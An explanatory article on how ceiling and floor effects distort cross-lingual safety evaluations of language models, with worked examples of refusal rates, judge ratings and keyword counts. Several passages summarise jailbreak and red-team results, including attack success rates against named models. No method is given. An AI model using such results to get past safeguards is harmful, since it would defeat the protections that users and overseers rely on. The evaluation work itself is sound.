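# Ceiling and Floor Effects in Cross-Lingual Safety Evaluations of Language Models

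## What ceiling and floor effects are, and how safety is scored across languages

A ceiling effect is a loss of information that occurs when scores are so close to the top of a scale that further increases cannot show. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom, where further decreases cannot show. For example, if half a class gets full marks on an easy exam, teachers cannot use the marks to rank those pupils or to detect any improvement from extra lessons.

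Safety evaluations of language models run into both effects because most safety scores are rates between 0 and 100%. A model that already refuses 99 of 100 harmful prompts can improve by at most one point, however good its new safety training is. The problem is harder to spot when a test covers many languages. A model usually starts at a different level in each, so the same training may have room to add thirty points in one language and only one in another. Readers who compare the gains can easily attribute the difference to the languages themselves rather than to the starting scores.

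### One evaluation from start to finish

A cross-lingual evaluation usually begins with prompts in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries, which started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Human and machine translators put the prompts into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the results. Translation can change what a test measures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when native speakers checked MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, a question about hot-wiring a car turned out to have been translated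 as a question about warming one.

Next, the model answers every prompt in every language. A second language model, the judge, usually does most of the grading, and people check some or all of its verdicts. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used graded valid answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe and anything lower as unsafe. This cutoff is convenient but loses detail, since a safety intervention that turned every 4 into a 5 would not change the final score. Some researchers count words instead. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, scored conversations between AI agents in 16 languages partly with a dictionary of telltale words for each language.

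Evaluators combine the grades into one number per language. This may be a refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, or an attack success rate, the share that it answers harmfully. Vij and colleagues used an acceptability rate, the share of answers that met their criteria for safety and relevance. It averaged 85.1% for one of their two models and 73.7% for the other.

The joint exercise did not test whether a safety intervention works, which requires applying the intervention and scoring the model again. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two "abliterated" Llama models, whose refusal behaviour had been removed, and compared them before and after multilingual safety training. The baseline is the score before or without the intervention. The change is the score with the intervention minus the baseline in the same language.

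The last step is to sort the languages into groups, for instance by how much training text each language has, and compare the changes. The invented figures below show how this comparison can go wrong. They are refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts, so higher is better.

| Language | Baseline | With the intervention | Change | Room to move upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 100 | +1 | 1 |
| B | 95 | 98 | +3 | 5 |
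| C | 70 | 84 | +14 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 78 | +18 | 40 |

Languages A and B gained 2 points on average, while C and D gained 16. Statisticians call this 14-point difference an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of the intervention's effect differs between groups. A and B could not have averaged a 16-point gain, because their room to move (the distance from the baseline to the limit in the direction of the expected change) averaged only 3 points. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone whether the intervention was less effective for A and B or equally effective, with the limit hiding part of the gain.

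A high baseline hides improvement but not deterioration. Language A's score can rise by only one point but can fall by 99. If the intervention had backfired and the model had begun to comply with harmful requests, the score could have fallen a long way.

A scale's limit can also affect scores that are close to it but haven't reached it. *The Diabetes Treatment Satisfaction Questionnaire change version (DTSQc) evaluated in insulin glargine* counted satisfaction scores of 30 or more, out of a maximum of 36, as "at ceiling" because people just short of the maximum also had "very little room to show increases or decreases".

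Real safety scores do get this close to the ceiling. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, a safety document issued with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, gives the share of harmless responses to harmful requests as 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. The gain of 1.49 points is more than half of the 2.73 points that separated the older model from a perfect score. These are overall rates, with no breakdown by language. In July 2026 Anthropic was still describing the rates for a much later model, Claude Opus 5, as high.

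### The tendency behind the score

A model can keep becoming more robust after it has refused everything on the list. To describe this, analysts assume that the score reflects an underlying tendency with no upper or lower limit. They place this tendency on a latent scale, and the observed score is a bounded reading of it. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson, 2019) makes this idea central to its account of ceiling and floor effects. In that account, scores bunch up near a limit and the measure stops responding to changes in the latent variable.

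Nobody observes the latent scale directly, so an analyst has to choose a formula that connects it to the score. For rates, the usual choice is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the rate as a number between 0 and 1 and log is the natural logarithm. A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 90% about 2.2, and a rate of 99% about 4.6. On this scale, an increase from 90% to 99% counts as nearly the same improvement as one from 99% to 99.9%. Šimkovic and colleagues treat the formula as one of several valid ways to map a bounded scale onto an unbounded one, and in their simulations the results depended on how well the chosen formula fitted the data. Evaluators should therefore state that their choice of formula is an assumption.

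### Which way the score runs

"Ceiling" and "floor" describe where scores fall on a scale, not whether a model is safe. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful prompts and gives a harmful answer to the last one, the same behaviour puts its refusal rate near the ceiling and its attack success rate near the floor. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* reports that favourable opinions produced both effects in one study, because they clustered near the top of some scales and near the bottom of others.

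The refusal rate and the attack success rate do not always add up to 100%. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) has the judge decide separately whether the assistant refused and whether it produced a harmful or inappropriate response, and an answer can do neither. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, answers 19 harmlessly and gives one harmful answer. Its refusal rate can rise by 20 points before reaching the ceiling, but its attack success rate can fall by only one point before reaching the floor. An evaluator who reports only the attack success rate therefore has a floor problem that the refusal rate would have avoided, although the refusal rate measures something somewhat different.

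Fukui's 16-language study uses a composite score, the Collective Pathology Index (CPI), which rises as the behaviour of a group of agents gets worse. A positive change in CPI therefore means the group behaved worse under the safety intervention. Fukui suggested that three very small positive changes might reflect ceiling or floor effects. On this index, a ceiling could hide harm and a floor could hide benefit, which is the reverse of a refusal rate.

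### A limit of the behaviour or a limit of the test

A score can be near its limit for either of two reasons. The behaviour itself may have reached its limit, meaning the model refuses practically every harmful request anyone could make in that language. The intervention then has nothing left to repair, so a small change in the score is accurate. Alternatively, the test may be too easy or too hard to detect differences that exist. Medical researchers know this second case well. *Implications for post critical illness trial design* explains that recovering patients may show no improvement because the scale cannot assess their more demanding everyday activities.

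Harder prompts can help distinguish the two. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on harmful requests adapted to local cultures, first without and then with jailbreak wording. On the plain requests in one of their two test sets, the attack success rate was 1.8% for Apertus-v1.5-8B-IT and 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, so both models appeared to be at the floor. With jailbreak wording, the rate was 24.6% for Apertus and below 0.1% for Qwen. The plain requests were too easy a test for Apertus, and a safety measure that reduced its failures under attack might have changed its score on them by only a point or so.

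Qwen may really be close to the lowest possible rate of harmful answers, at least against attacks of this kind. But it also refused 31.1% of harmless prompts with similar wording. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the experts who checked the data agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Still, a model can get close to zero harmful answers partly by refusing many prompts, harmful or not, and the attack success rate alone doesn't reveal this.

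The simplest form of item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that Zhang and colleagues use, shows why harder prompts help distinguish between robust systems. In this model, the probability of a safe answer depends only on the system's robustness minus the prompt's difficulty, both measured on the same latent scale. Two systems with robustness 4 and 5 would answer a prompt of difficulty 0 safely about 98% and 99% of the time, a difference few tests could detect. On a prompt of difficulty 4, the rates would be 50% and about 73%. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts with safe-answer rates below 5% or above 95% when they chose the items used to place their languages on a common scale.

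A multilingual safety test can also be too hard for a model in some languages. Many jailbreaks depend on a long role-play, and a model that cannot follow the role-play in Bengali will not produce the harmful answer it is meant to elicit. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that harmfulness scores on such prompts fell in every language after translation. They fell even among answers that were not refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for these answers dropped from 73 out of 100 in English to 51 in other languages. The researchers attribute this to weaker comprehension rather than safer behaviour. They also point to a cap on answer length, which cut off more of the non-English answers and so made them less specific and less convincing. Both problems lower a language's harmfulness score without making the model safer, and they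 leave less measured harm for an intervention to remove.

This explanation needs checking case by case. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of incomprehension only in the Grok models. When they checked those models, they found it in 2.2% of responses, and correcting for it changed the jailbreak success rate by less than 1%.

The judge can cause the same problem. In the joint exercise, people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreements involved answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, many of which the judge rated acceptable. A lenient judge puts the score closer to the ceiling than the model's behaviour warrants. If the judge is more lenient in some languages than in others, the room for scores to improve will differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the model.

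An evaluator with a small or uneven set of changes therefore has three things to find out, in this order:

1. Is the score near a limit, in the direction in which the effect should go?
2. Could that limit account for a small change?
3. Could it account for a difference between groups of languages?

Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the other two, as a dispute in psychology recounted by Šimkovic and colleagues shows. In 2008 Schnall reported that people who had just read words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference. Schnall pointed out that ratings in the replication were higher overall, with many at the top of the scale, and argued that a ceiling effect had hidden the result. Other researchers then reanalysed the data with methods designed to handle a ceiling and still found no effect. One of them simulated ratings with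 similar crowding at the top of the scale and an effect as large as the original. An ordinary statistical test detected the effect in 70 to 84% of the simulated replications, depending on the settings.

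## Check how close each language's score is to its limits

How close a score is to its limit depends partly on the kind of score. A refusal rate cannot go above 100%, a judge's rating cannot go above the top grade, and a count of telltale words cannot fall below zero. Some languages reach these limits well before others, and the model's behaviour is only one reason.

### Refusal and harmful-response rates

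When a score is a rate, you can find its distance from a limit with one subtraction. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes suitable figures. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and counted the harmless responses. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counted the refusals, an error that evaluators call over-refusal.

| Language | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Room to move upward (points) | Refusals of harmless requests |
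|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.89 | 0.37% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.39 | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.36 | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.28 | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.28 | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 0.22 | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 0.13 | 1.09% |

All seven languages are effectively at the ceiling. Anthropic describes these tests as nearly saturated and keeps them because they can still show when a model has got worse. Although most safety training data is in English, English has the lowest rate and nearly seven times as much room to improve as Arabic. A safety measure that raised the English rate by half a point could not raise the rate of any other language in the table by as much.

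The model may simply be more cautious in Arabic and Hindi, which would help explain the order. These languages have the highest rates on harmful requests and also the most refusals of harmless ones (last column). But the two rates don't always rise together. French and Korean have the same rate on harmful requests, yet the model refused harmless requests about one and a half times as often in Korean.

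The same card reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time in Korean and 98.60% in English. From that model to Opus 4.6, the rate rose by 2.63 points in Korean and 0.51 in English. The English rate could not have risen as much as the Korean rate, because it was only 1.40 points below 100%. But it rose by little more than a third of that amount, so the ceiling alone does not explain the smaller gain.

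The setting of a test can matter as much as the language in determining how far a score can rise. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% when developers reach the model directly, with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where the model does receive them. An evaluator testing a new safety measure therefore has about eleven times as much room to measure improvement in the first setting as in the second. Anthropic pooled its seven languages for this result, so readers cannot tell whether the 5.33-point shortfall in the first setting is spread evenly or comes mostly from one or two languages.

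### Why languages start at different distances from a limit

Developers do not train their models equally in every language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Developers may have done work they did not report, so five is a minimum.

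When a model gets less safety training in one language than in another, its score in that language has more room to improve. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores for an early version of ChatGPT from 2022, which got 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali. Better training could have added at most 1 point in English but more than 37 in Bengali. The Opus 4.6 rates suggest that developers can close most of such a gap, at least in the seven languages that Anthropic tests, which do not include Bengali.

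The amount of text available in a language is a poor predictor of its starting score. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scored models in 12 languages on a vulnerability measure where lower is safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 5.93 in Thai and 28.27 in Hungarian, which the paper classes as medium-resource languages. A harm-reducing intervention could therefore lower the score nearly five times as much in Hungarian as in Thai. An evaluator who checks only the average for medium-resource languages would miss this difference.

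Faulty translation can create an unexpected limit on scores. When Ning and colleagues had a language model translate English prompts without further checks, they found errors in 71% of the Bengali versions and 36% of the Malay ones. Automatic review, rewriting and human correction cut these figures to 12% and 3%. Some translation errors remove the harm from a prompt. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 papers, found that many evaluators skip the correction stage. Ning and colleagues also cite evidence that translated prompts draw out much less toxic text than material written by native speakers, so a translated test may be easier.

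Suppose that 30 of 100 harmful prompts become harmless in translation, and the model answers all 30 normally. Its refusal rate on the full set cannot exceed 70%, however good its safety training. An evaluator who looks only for scores near 100% would miss this ceiling. The harmless prompts also lower the reported attack success rate. If the model gives harmful answers to 20% of the 70 intact prompts, the reported rate is 14%. An intervention that halves the true rate then lowers the reported rate by 7 points instead of 10.

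Poor comprehension of prompts lowers a model's attack success rate, as it seems to have done with the translated role-plays. It also lowers the refusal rate, because a confused answer is rarely a refusal. The model then looks safer by attack success rate but less safe by refusal rate.

Weak safety training and weak comprehension also have opposite effects on the attack success rate. A model with little safety training in a language tries to comply more often, but if it also understands the language poorly, many of its attempts fail, so its score can fall in the middle of the range and look ordinary. An intervention that improves both safety and comprehension could then leave the score unchanged or even raise it.

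### Judge ratings on a short scale

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani give figures on how a judge's leniency can differ between English and Farsi. They collected three models' answers to 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask a chatbot, with each question asked in both languages. Automated judges rated how well each answer complied with a written safety policy, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. A researcher fluent in both languages rated the same answers by hand. One judge, FlowJudge, used a scale from 1 (clearly harmful) to 5 (fully safe). In the table below, its rating is the average for the two versions of the policy.

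| Answers rated | Human rating | FlowJudge rating | Room left on human rating | Room left on FlowJudge rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 4.53 | 4.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.36 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.60 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.53 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.74 | 1.45 | 0.26 |

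The human rater rated the Farsi answers worse than the English ones for all three models. FlowJudge's scores showed the same pattern for Gemini but were higher in Farsi for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. An evaluator who relied on FlowJudge would conclude that Mistral Small had about half as much room to improve in Farsi as in English, while by the human ratings it had about 60% more room in Farsi.

Pakzad and Nissani also counted how often a rating moved by 2 points or more when only the language of the policy changed. FlowJudge's ratings moved that much for at most 2 of 60 answers per model, while those of another judge, Glider, did so for 22 to 32 of the 60. But FlowJudge gives nearly everything a 4 or 5, which leaves little room for its ratings to differ between languages. The researchers warn that its stability may reflect "broad leniency" rather than sound judgment in both languages. Glider's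 ratings were not trustworthy either, even though its averages were mostly near the middle of its 0–4 scale.

A third judge, built on GPT-5-nano, gave only a pass or a fail. Its verdict changed with the language of the policy in 10 to 21% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answer.

This was a small experiment, with 30 questions per language and one human rater, and the researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once. It shows that a lenient judge can reverse the order of two languages, but not how often this happens. The joint exercise by AI safety institutes covered more languages, and the rate of disagreement between people and the judge also varied by language.

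Evaluators sometimes use safeguard models, built to filter harmful content, as judges, as Ning and colleagues did for answers that were not refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that safeguards often perform worse outside English, so the judge may be weakest in the same languages as the model it grades.

### Keyword counts

A keyword count has a floor at zero and usually no fixed ceiling, though answer length limits it in practice. The floor becomes a problem when the word list suits some languages better than others.

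English words have few forms, so a list that contains "poison" and "poisons" catches most uses of the noun. Hungarian adds endings to mark grammatical roles, and sometimes the stem changes too. The Hungarian for "poison" is *méreg*, "with poison" is *méreggel*, and the direct-object form is *mérget*. A search for the whole word *méreg* misses the other two forms, and a search for words that begin with *méreg* finds *méreggel* but misses *mérget*. Chinese has almost no inflection, but it does not put spaces between words, so a program that looks for separate words can fail there too.

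Suppose conversations in two languages contain five abusive words each on average, and the word list catches all of them in one language but only a fifth in the other. The recorded averages are 5 and 1. If the words occur at random, fewer than 1% of conversations in the first language will score zero, compared with about 37% in the second. An intervention that halves the abuse in both languages lowers the first average by 2.5 and the second by only 0.5. The second language seems to start near the floor and benefit less, although the behaviour is the same in both.

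Words missing from a list of abusive terms push the score towards the harmless end, while gaps in a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" make the refusal rate too low and hide a ceiling. Ning and colleagues combine keywords with a small language model to detect refusals, which should recover some of the phrases that the list misses. To measure the gaps, a native speaker of each language can mark every relevant word or phrase in a sample of answers, and the evaluator can calculate what share of them the list found.

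### Composites of standardised parts

A composite adds several measures with different units. One component of Fukui's CPI, for example, measures monologue. Evaluators usually standardise each measure first by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Standardising moves a score's limits but doesn't remove them. For example, if a keyword count has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 across all languages, a count of zero becomes (0 − 4)/4 = −1, the lowest possible value for that part. If the composite adds a harm rating from 1 to 5 with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest value for the rating is (1 − 2.5)/1 = −1.5, so the lowest possible composite is −2.5.

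Two languages can have the same composite but different amounts of room to fall. The first has an average count of 4 and an average rating of 2.5, which gives 0 + 0 = 0. The second has a count of 0 and a rating of 3.5, which gives −1 + 1 = 0. Both appear to be 2.5 above the floor. But an intervention that would normally lower the count by 2 and the rating by 0.5 lowers the composite by 1 in the first language and by only 0.5 in the second, because the second language's count is already 0.

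Some analysts standardise scores within each language instead of across all of them. Every language then has an average of zero, which hides the differences in baseline. This method can also exaggerate small changes near a limit. If 99 of 100 conversations have a count of zero and one has a count of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1. If one more conversation had a count of 1, the average would rise by only 0.01, but that is a tenth of a standard deviation.

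### A diagnostic checklist

Most of these checks need the individual scores and answers rather than the averages. An evaluator should run them separately for each language, and on the baseline before looking at any change.

1. Plot the distribution of scores. If every answer gets a 4 on a five-point scale, the average is 4. If three quarters of the answers get a 5 and the rest get a 1, the average is also 4, but most of those answers cannot improve and the others have the whole scale ahead of them.

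2. Count the scores at each extreme, and count those one step away as well. Do this for both ends of the scale. A language can have many answers at the top and many at the bottom, in which case an intervention may have trouble showing either a benefit or a harm.

3. Run each prompt several times and count the prompts on which every run agrees. Take two languages with a refusal rate of 90% on 100 prompts. In one, the model always refuses 90 prompts and never refuses the other 10. In the other, it refuses each prompt nine times in ten, and with five runs about 59 prompts will show a refusal every time. A slight increase in caution could raise the rate in the second language and leave the first untouched. Zhang and colleagues' filter on very easy and very hard prompts rests on the same idea. Five runs cannot prove that a prompt is stuck, however. Five refusals out of five are still compatible,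 at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that fails to refuse as much as 45% of the time.

4. Ask native speakers to read a sample of answers that the judge called safe. They should sort them into answers that declined the request, answers that understood it and responded harmlessly, and answers that missed the point. Zhang and colleagues' check for incomprehension is a model for this. The sample has to suit the room available. If readers find no confused answers among 100, the true share could still be about 3%, which is more than the whole distance to the ceiling in many current tests. Readers should look at some "unsafe" answers too, since a judge can err in either direction.

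5. Break a composite into its parts and repeat the first two checks on each one, in the original units. A part that sits at zero in most conversations cannot fall any further, whatever the total suggests.

The native speakers should also read the judge's reasons for its grades. Pakzad and Nissani found that Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and such invented details were more common when Farsi was involved. If the judge invents a reason for a grade, its other grades in that language may also be unreliable, even if the grade itself is plausible.

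A reader who has only the averages from someone else's evaluation can still calculate how far each language's score is from its limits, check whether the evaluator reports refusals of harmless prompts, and look for a description of how hard the test was. That description is often missing. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that only 30% of the datasets they reviewed explicitly stated that they contained adversarial examples, such as jailbreaks.

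### The 15% convention

The second check depends on how many extreme scores count as too many. Researchers who work with health questionnaires often report a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the best possible score, and a floor effect if more than 15% get the worst.

Many of them cite *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (Terwee and colleagues, 2007) for this rule. The paper's stated basis for its criteria, including the one for floor and ceiling effects, was "existing guidelines and consensus within our research group". Expert consensus is a reasonable place to start, but it is not a finding that measurement suddenly fails at 15%. A language with 16% of its scores at the top hardly differs from one with 14%.

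The 15% rule also assumes a questionnaire with many possible totals, but a yes-or-no score has only two. If a model refuses 60% of harmful prompts, 60% of its answers have the best possible score and 40% have the worst. By the rule, this test has both a ceiling effect and a floor effect, although the refusal rate could still move 30 points in either direction. Even on a five-point scale, the rule does not count answers just below the top or account for the size of the change the evaluator hopes to detect. If 10% of scores are at the ceiling, which is under the rule's threshold, an intervention that mainly affects those answers may produce no measurable change.

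The threshold is most useful as a flag for judge ratings and for the separate parts of a composite score. If some languages exceed it and others do not, the evaluator should look at the score distributions before comparing the languages.

### Repairs before the main run

Ceiling and floor effects are much easier to prevent before the main experiment than to correct for afterwards. The first step is to run a pilot in every language on the model without the intervention. Fifty prompts per language are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to measure small differences. If a model handles all 50 safely, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. An evaluator who uses the pilot to choose prompts should collect fresh answers for the baseline, because some prompts will have had middling scores only by luck. Choosing different prompts for each language would leave every language's score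 room to rise or fall, but the scores would then come from different tests.

Harder prompts can lower pilot scores that are near the ceiling, but prompts that look harder may not be harder for the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic generated a new set of harmful requests with less explicit wording. The model responded harmlessly to 99.18% of them, compared with 99.11% of the old prompts in English, so the new set moved its score no further from the ceiling. The harder harmless requests, which included long justifications, worked much better for older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.04% of the original ones in English. Anthropic ran both new sets only in English, so neither can help compare languages.

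The new set of harmful prompts had 5,000 in each of 14 policy areas, enough to make a gap of a tenth of a point between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor statistically significant. Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models. Adding prompts of the same difficulty makes small differences easier to detect, but scores stay just as close to their limit.

A model can score much further from the ceiling in longer conversations. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests and appropriately in 60% of multi-turn conversations, both without standing instructions. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so a moderate improvement would be hard to confirm. Anthropic also grades the conversations by different rules for each type of risk and advises against comparing scores between types.

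Prompts can also be hard for one model and easy for another. The success rate of attacks in Anthropic's automated browser test had fallen close to zero for two Claude models. Professional testers then developed new attacks against one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, and succeeded at least once in 80.41% of 148 test environments. The same attacks worked in 55.41% of the environments against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 0.68% against Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that attacks designed for Opus 4.6 may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. Similarly, if testers write jailbreaks in English and keep the ones that work, the translated versions may be weaker and keep scores in other languages closer to the floor. To avoid this, testers should develop some of the prompts in each language and test every prompt in all the languages.

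Some models and languages need easier prompts instead. If a model fails to refuse anything in one language, or cannot follow a long role-play, shorter and more direct requests will move its score away from the limit. Whether the new prompts are harder or easier, every language should get them, and the evaluator should keep running the old set as well, because results from the new set alone cannot be compared with earlier ones. When Anthropic added 12 harder cases to a test of malicious coding requests, older models scored below their published values because they did not consistently refuse the new ransomware tasks. Anthropic had rerun the older models, so readers could still compare them with the new one.

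Generating several answers to each prompt replaces a yes or no with a rate. Ten answers can show refusals of a prompt rising from nine to ten, a change that a single answer would usually miss. This doesn't help with a prompt that the model refuses every time. For rare failures, evaluators sometimes report the chance of at least one harmful answer in several attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts. With p at 1%, it is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Anthropic has reported attacks on computer-using agents in a similar way. Against Claude Mythos Preview with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 0.43% of the time with one attempt and 21.43% with 200, though it could refine its approach as it went. Such scores are interpretable only with the number of attempts, which has to be the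 same in every language. With too many attempts, the scores approach the opposite limit of 100%.

The last repair is a finer rubric. Ning and colleagues sort prompts into four levels of severity and weight mistakes by level. In their main setting, the three harmful levels have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so missing a severe danger counts more than missing a mild one. Strict grading can also leave more room between scores and their limits. Anthropic grades harmful requests conservatively to see more kinds of failure, and it counts as harmful some answers that refuse the request but then give related practical detail.

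More grades give people and judges more to disagree about, and a distinction that is clear in English may be hard to draw in another language, so evaluators should check agreement in every language before adopting a new rubric. They also won't be able to compare new scores with old ones unless they have kept the old answers and can grade them again.

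## Calculate how much a limit shrinks a real safety effect

Even after these repairs, some languages will start close to a limit. The evaluator then needs to know how large a change a successful intervention could produce in those languages. If it could change the score by only half a point, a half-point change is no evidence that the intervention failed.

### Refusal rates

Suppose an intervention raises a model's latent tendency to refuse by the same amount in every language. If log-odds are the latent scale, a latent value x gives a refusal rate of p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), known as the logistic function. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope at any point is p(1 − p), so a small latent shift d changes the rate by approximately

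d · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. A small shift in log-odds therefore moves a rate of 50% about 25 times as far as a rate of 99%.

The formula is only a rough guide for larger shifts because the slope changes along the curve. The table below uses the exact curve for an improvement of one log-odds unit. This is a large improvement, removing nearly two thirds of the remaining failures at a baseline of 99%.

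| Baseline refusal rate | Rate after a shift of one unit | Change (points) | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 | 66 |
| 80% | 91.6% | +11.6 | 140 |
| 95% | 98.1% | +3.1 | 540 |
| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 | 2,700 |

The last column gives roughly how many independent answers the evaluator needs in each condition, with and without the intervention, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The usual formula is n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Random variation also shrinks near a limit, but this only partly offsets the smaller change. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer falls fivefold, from about 0.5 at a rate of 50% to 0.1 at 99%, while the change to be detected falls about 37-fold.

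Testing current models can require even more answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, a one-unit improvement would add 0.56 percentage points to the English rate of 99.11% and 0.08 to the Arabic rate of 99.87%. Detecting these gains would take about 3,000 answers per arm in English and 20,700 in Arabic.

A shift of one unit in the other direction lowers a rate of 99% to 97.3%, and about 1,000 answers per arm would be enough to detect that harm.

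These numbers depend on the choice of curve. A normal curve, scaled to produce the same 23.1-point gain from 50%, gives a gain of 0.84 points from 99%, compared with 0.63 for the logistic curve.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Asking 270 prompts ten times each gives 2,700 answers, but these carry less information than answers to 2,700 different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variation in difficulty between prompts from the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Repeating prompts averages out only the second. In one of Miller's examples, with difficulty spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

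The design effect, a formula from survey research, measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt reduce the effective sample size. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,700 answers provide about as much information as 490 independent ones.

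Different prompts can also resemble each other, for example when testers build them from a few jailbreak templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of shared templates using maths problems. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Intervals meant to contain the correct score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they ignored the templates.

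The standard remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single problems, but with ten templates this raised the figure only to 85%. Qiu got 93 to 98% by estimating the correlation from a separate pilot and widening the intervals accordingly. With ten templates, the same correction reached only 76% for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Attack tests that allow many attempts use similar scores.

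Translations of the same prompt are related too, which matters when an evaluator averages across languages. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in many languages, or 2,500 versions in total. Allowing for the link between versions of a question made the standard error of the overall score 1.88 times as large.

Using the same prompts with and without the intervention has the opposite effect, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The evaluator should treat the change on each prompt as one observation. For an average over several languages, a prompt and its translations together form one observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows this principle by resampling whole questions along with their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations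 are 40 to 60% too small.

### Ratings cut off at the top

A cap on a judge's ratings shrinks an effect in a slightly different way. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed on the latent scale, and the judge reports the latent value up to a maximum of 5. An answer that deserves a 5.8 then gets a 5. Wang and Li (2025) describe capped scores this way in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*. Real judges usually give whole-number grades, so this model is an approximation.

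An improvement raises only the ratings that are below the maximum. A small latent shift d therefore changes the average rating by about d times the share of ratings below the maximum. If 84% of ratings are at the maximum of 5, only about 16% of the improvement appears in the average.

The table below gives exact results for a latent improvement of 0.5 when the latent standard deviation is 1.

| Latent average before | Ratings at the maximum before | Average rating before | Average rating after | Change in rating | Standardised change |
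|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.92 | 4.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.60 | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 84% | 4.92 | 4.97 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

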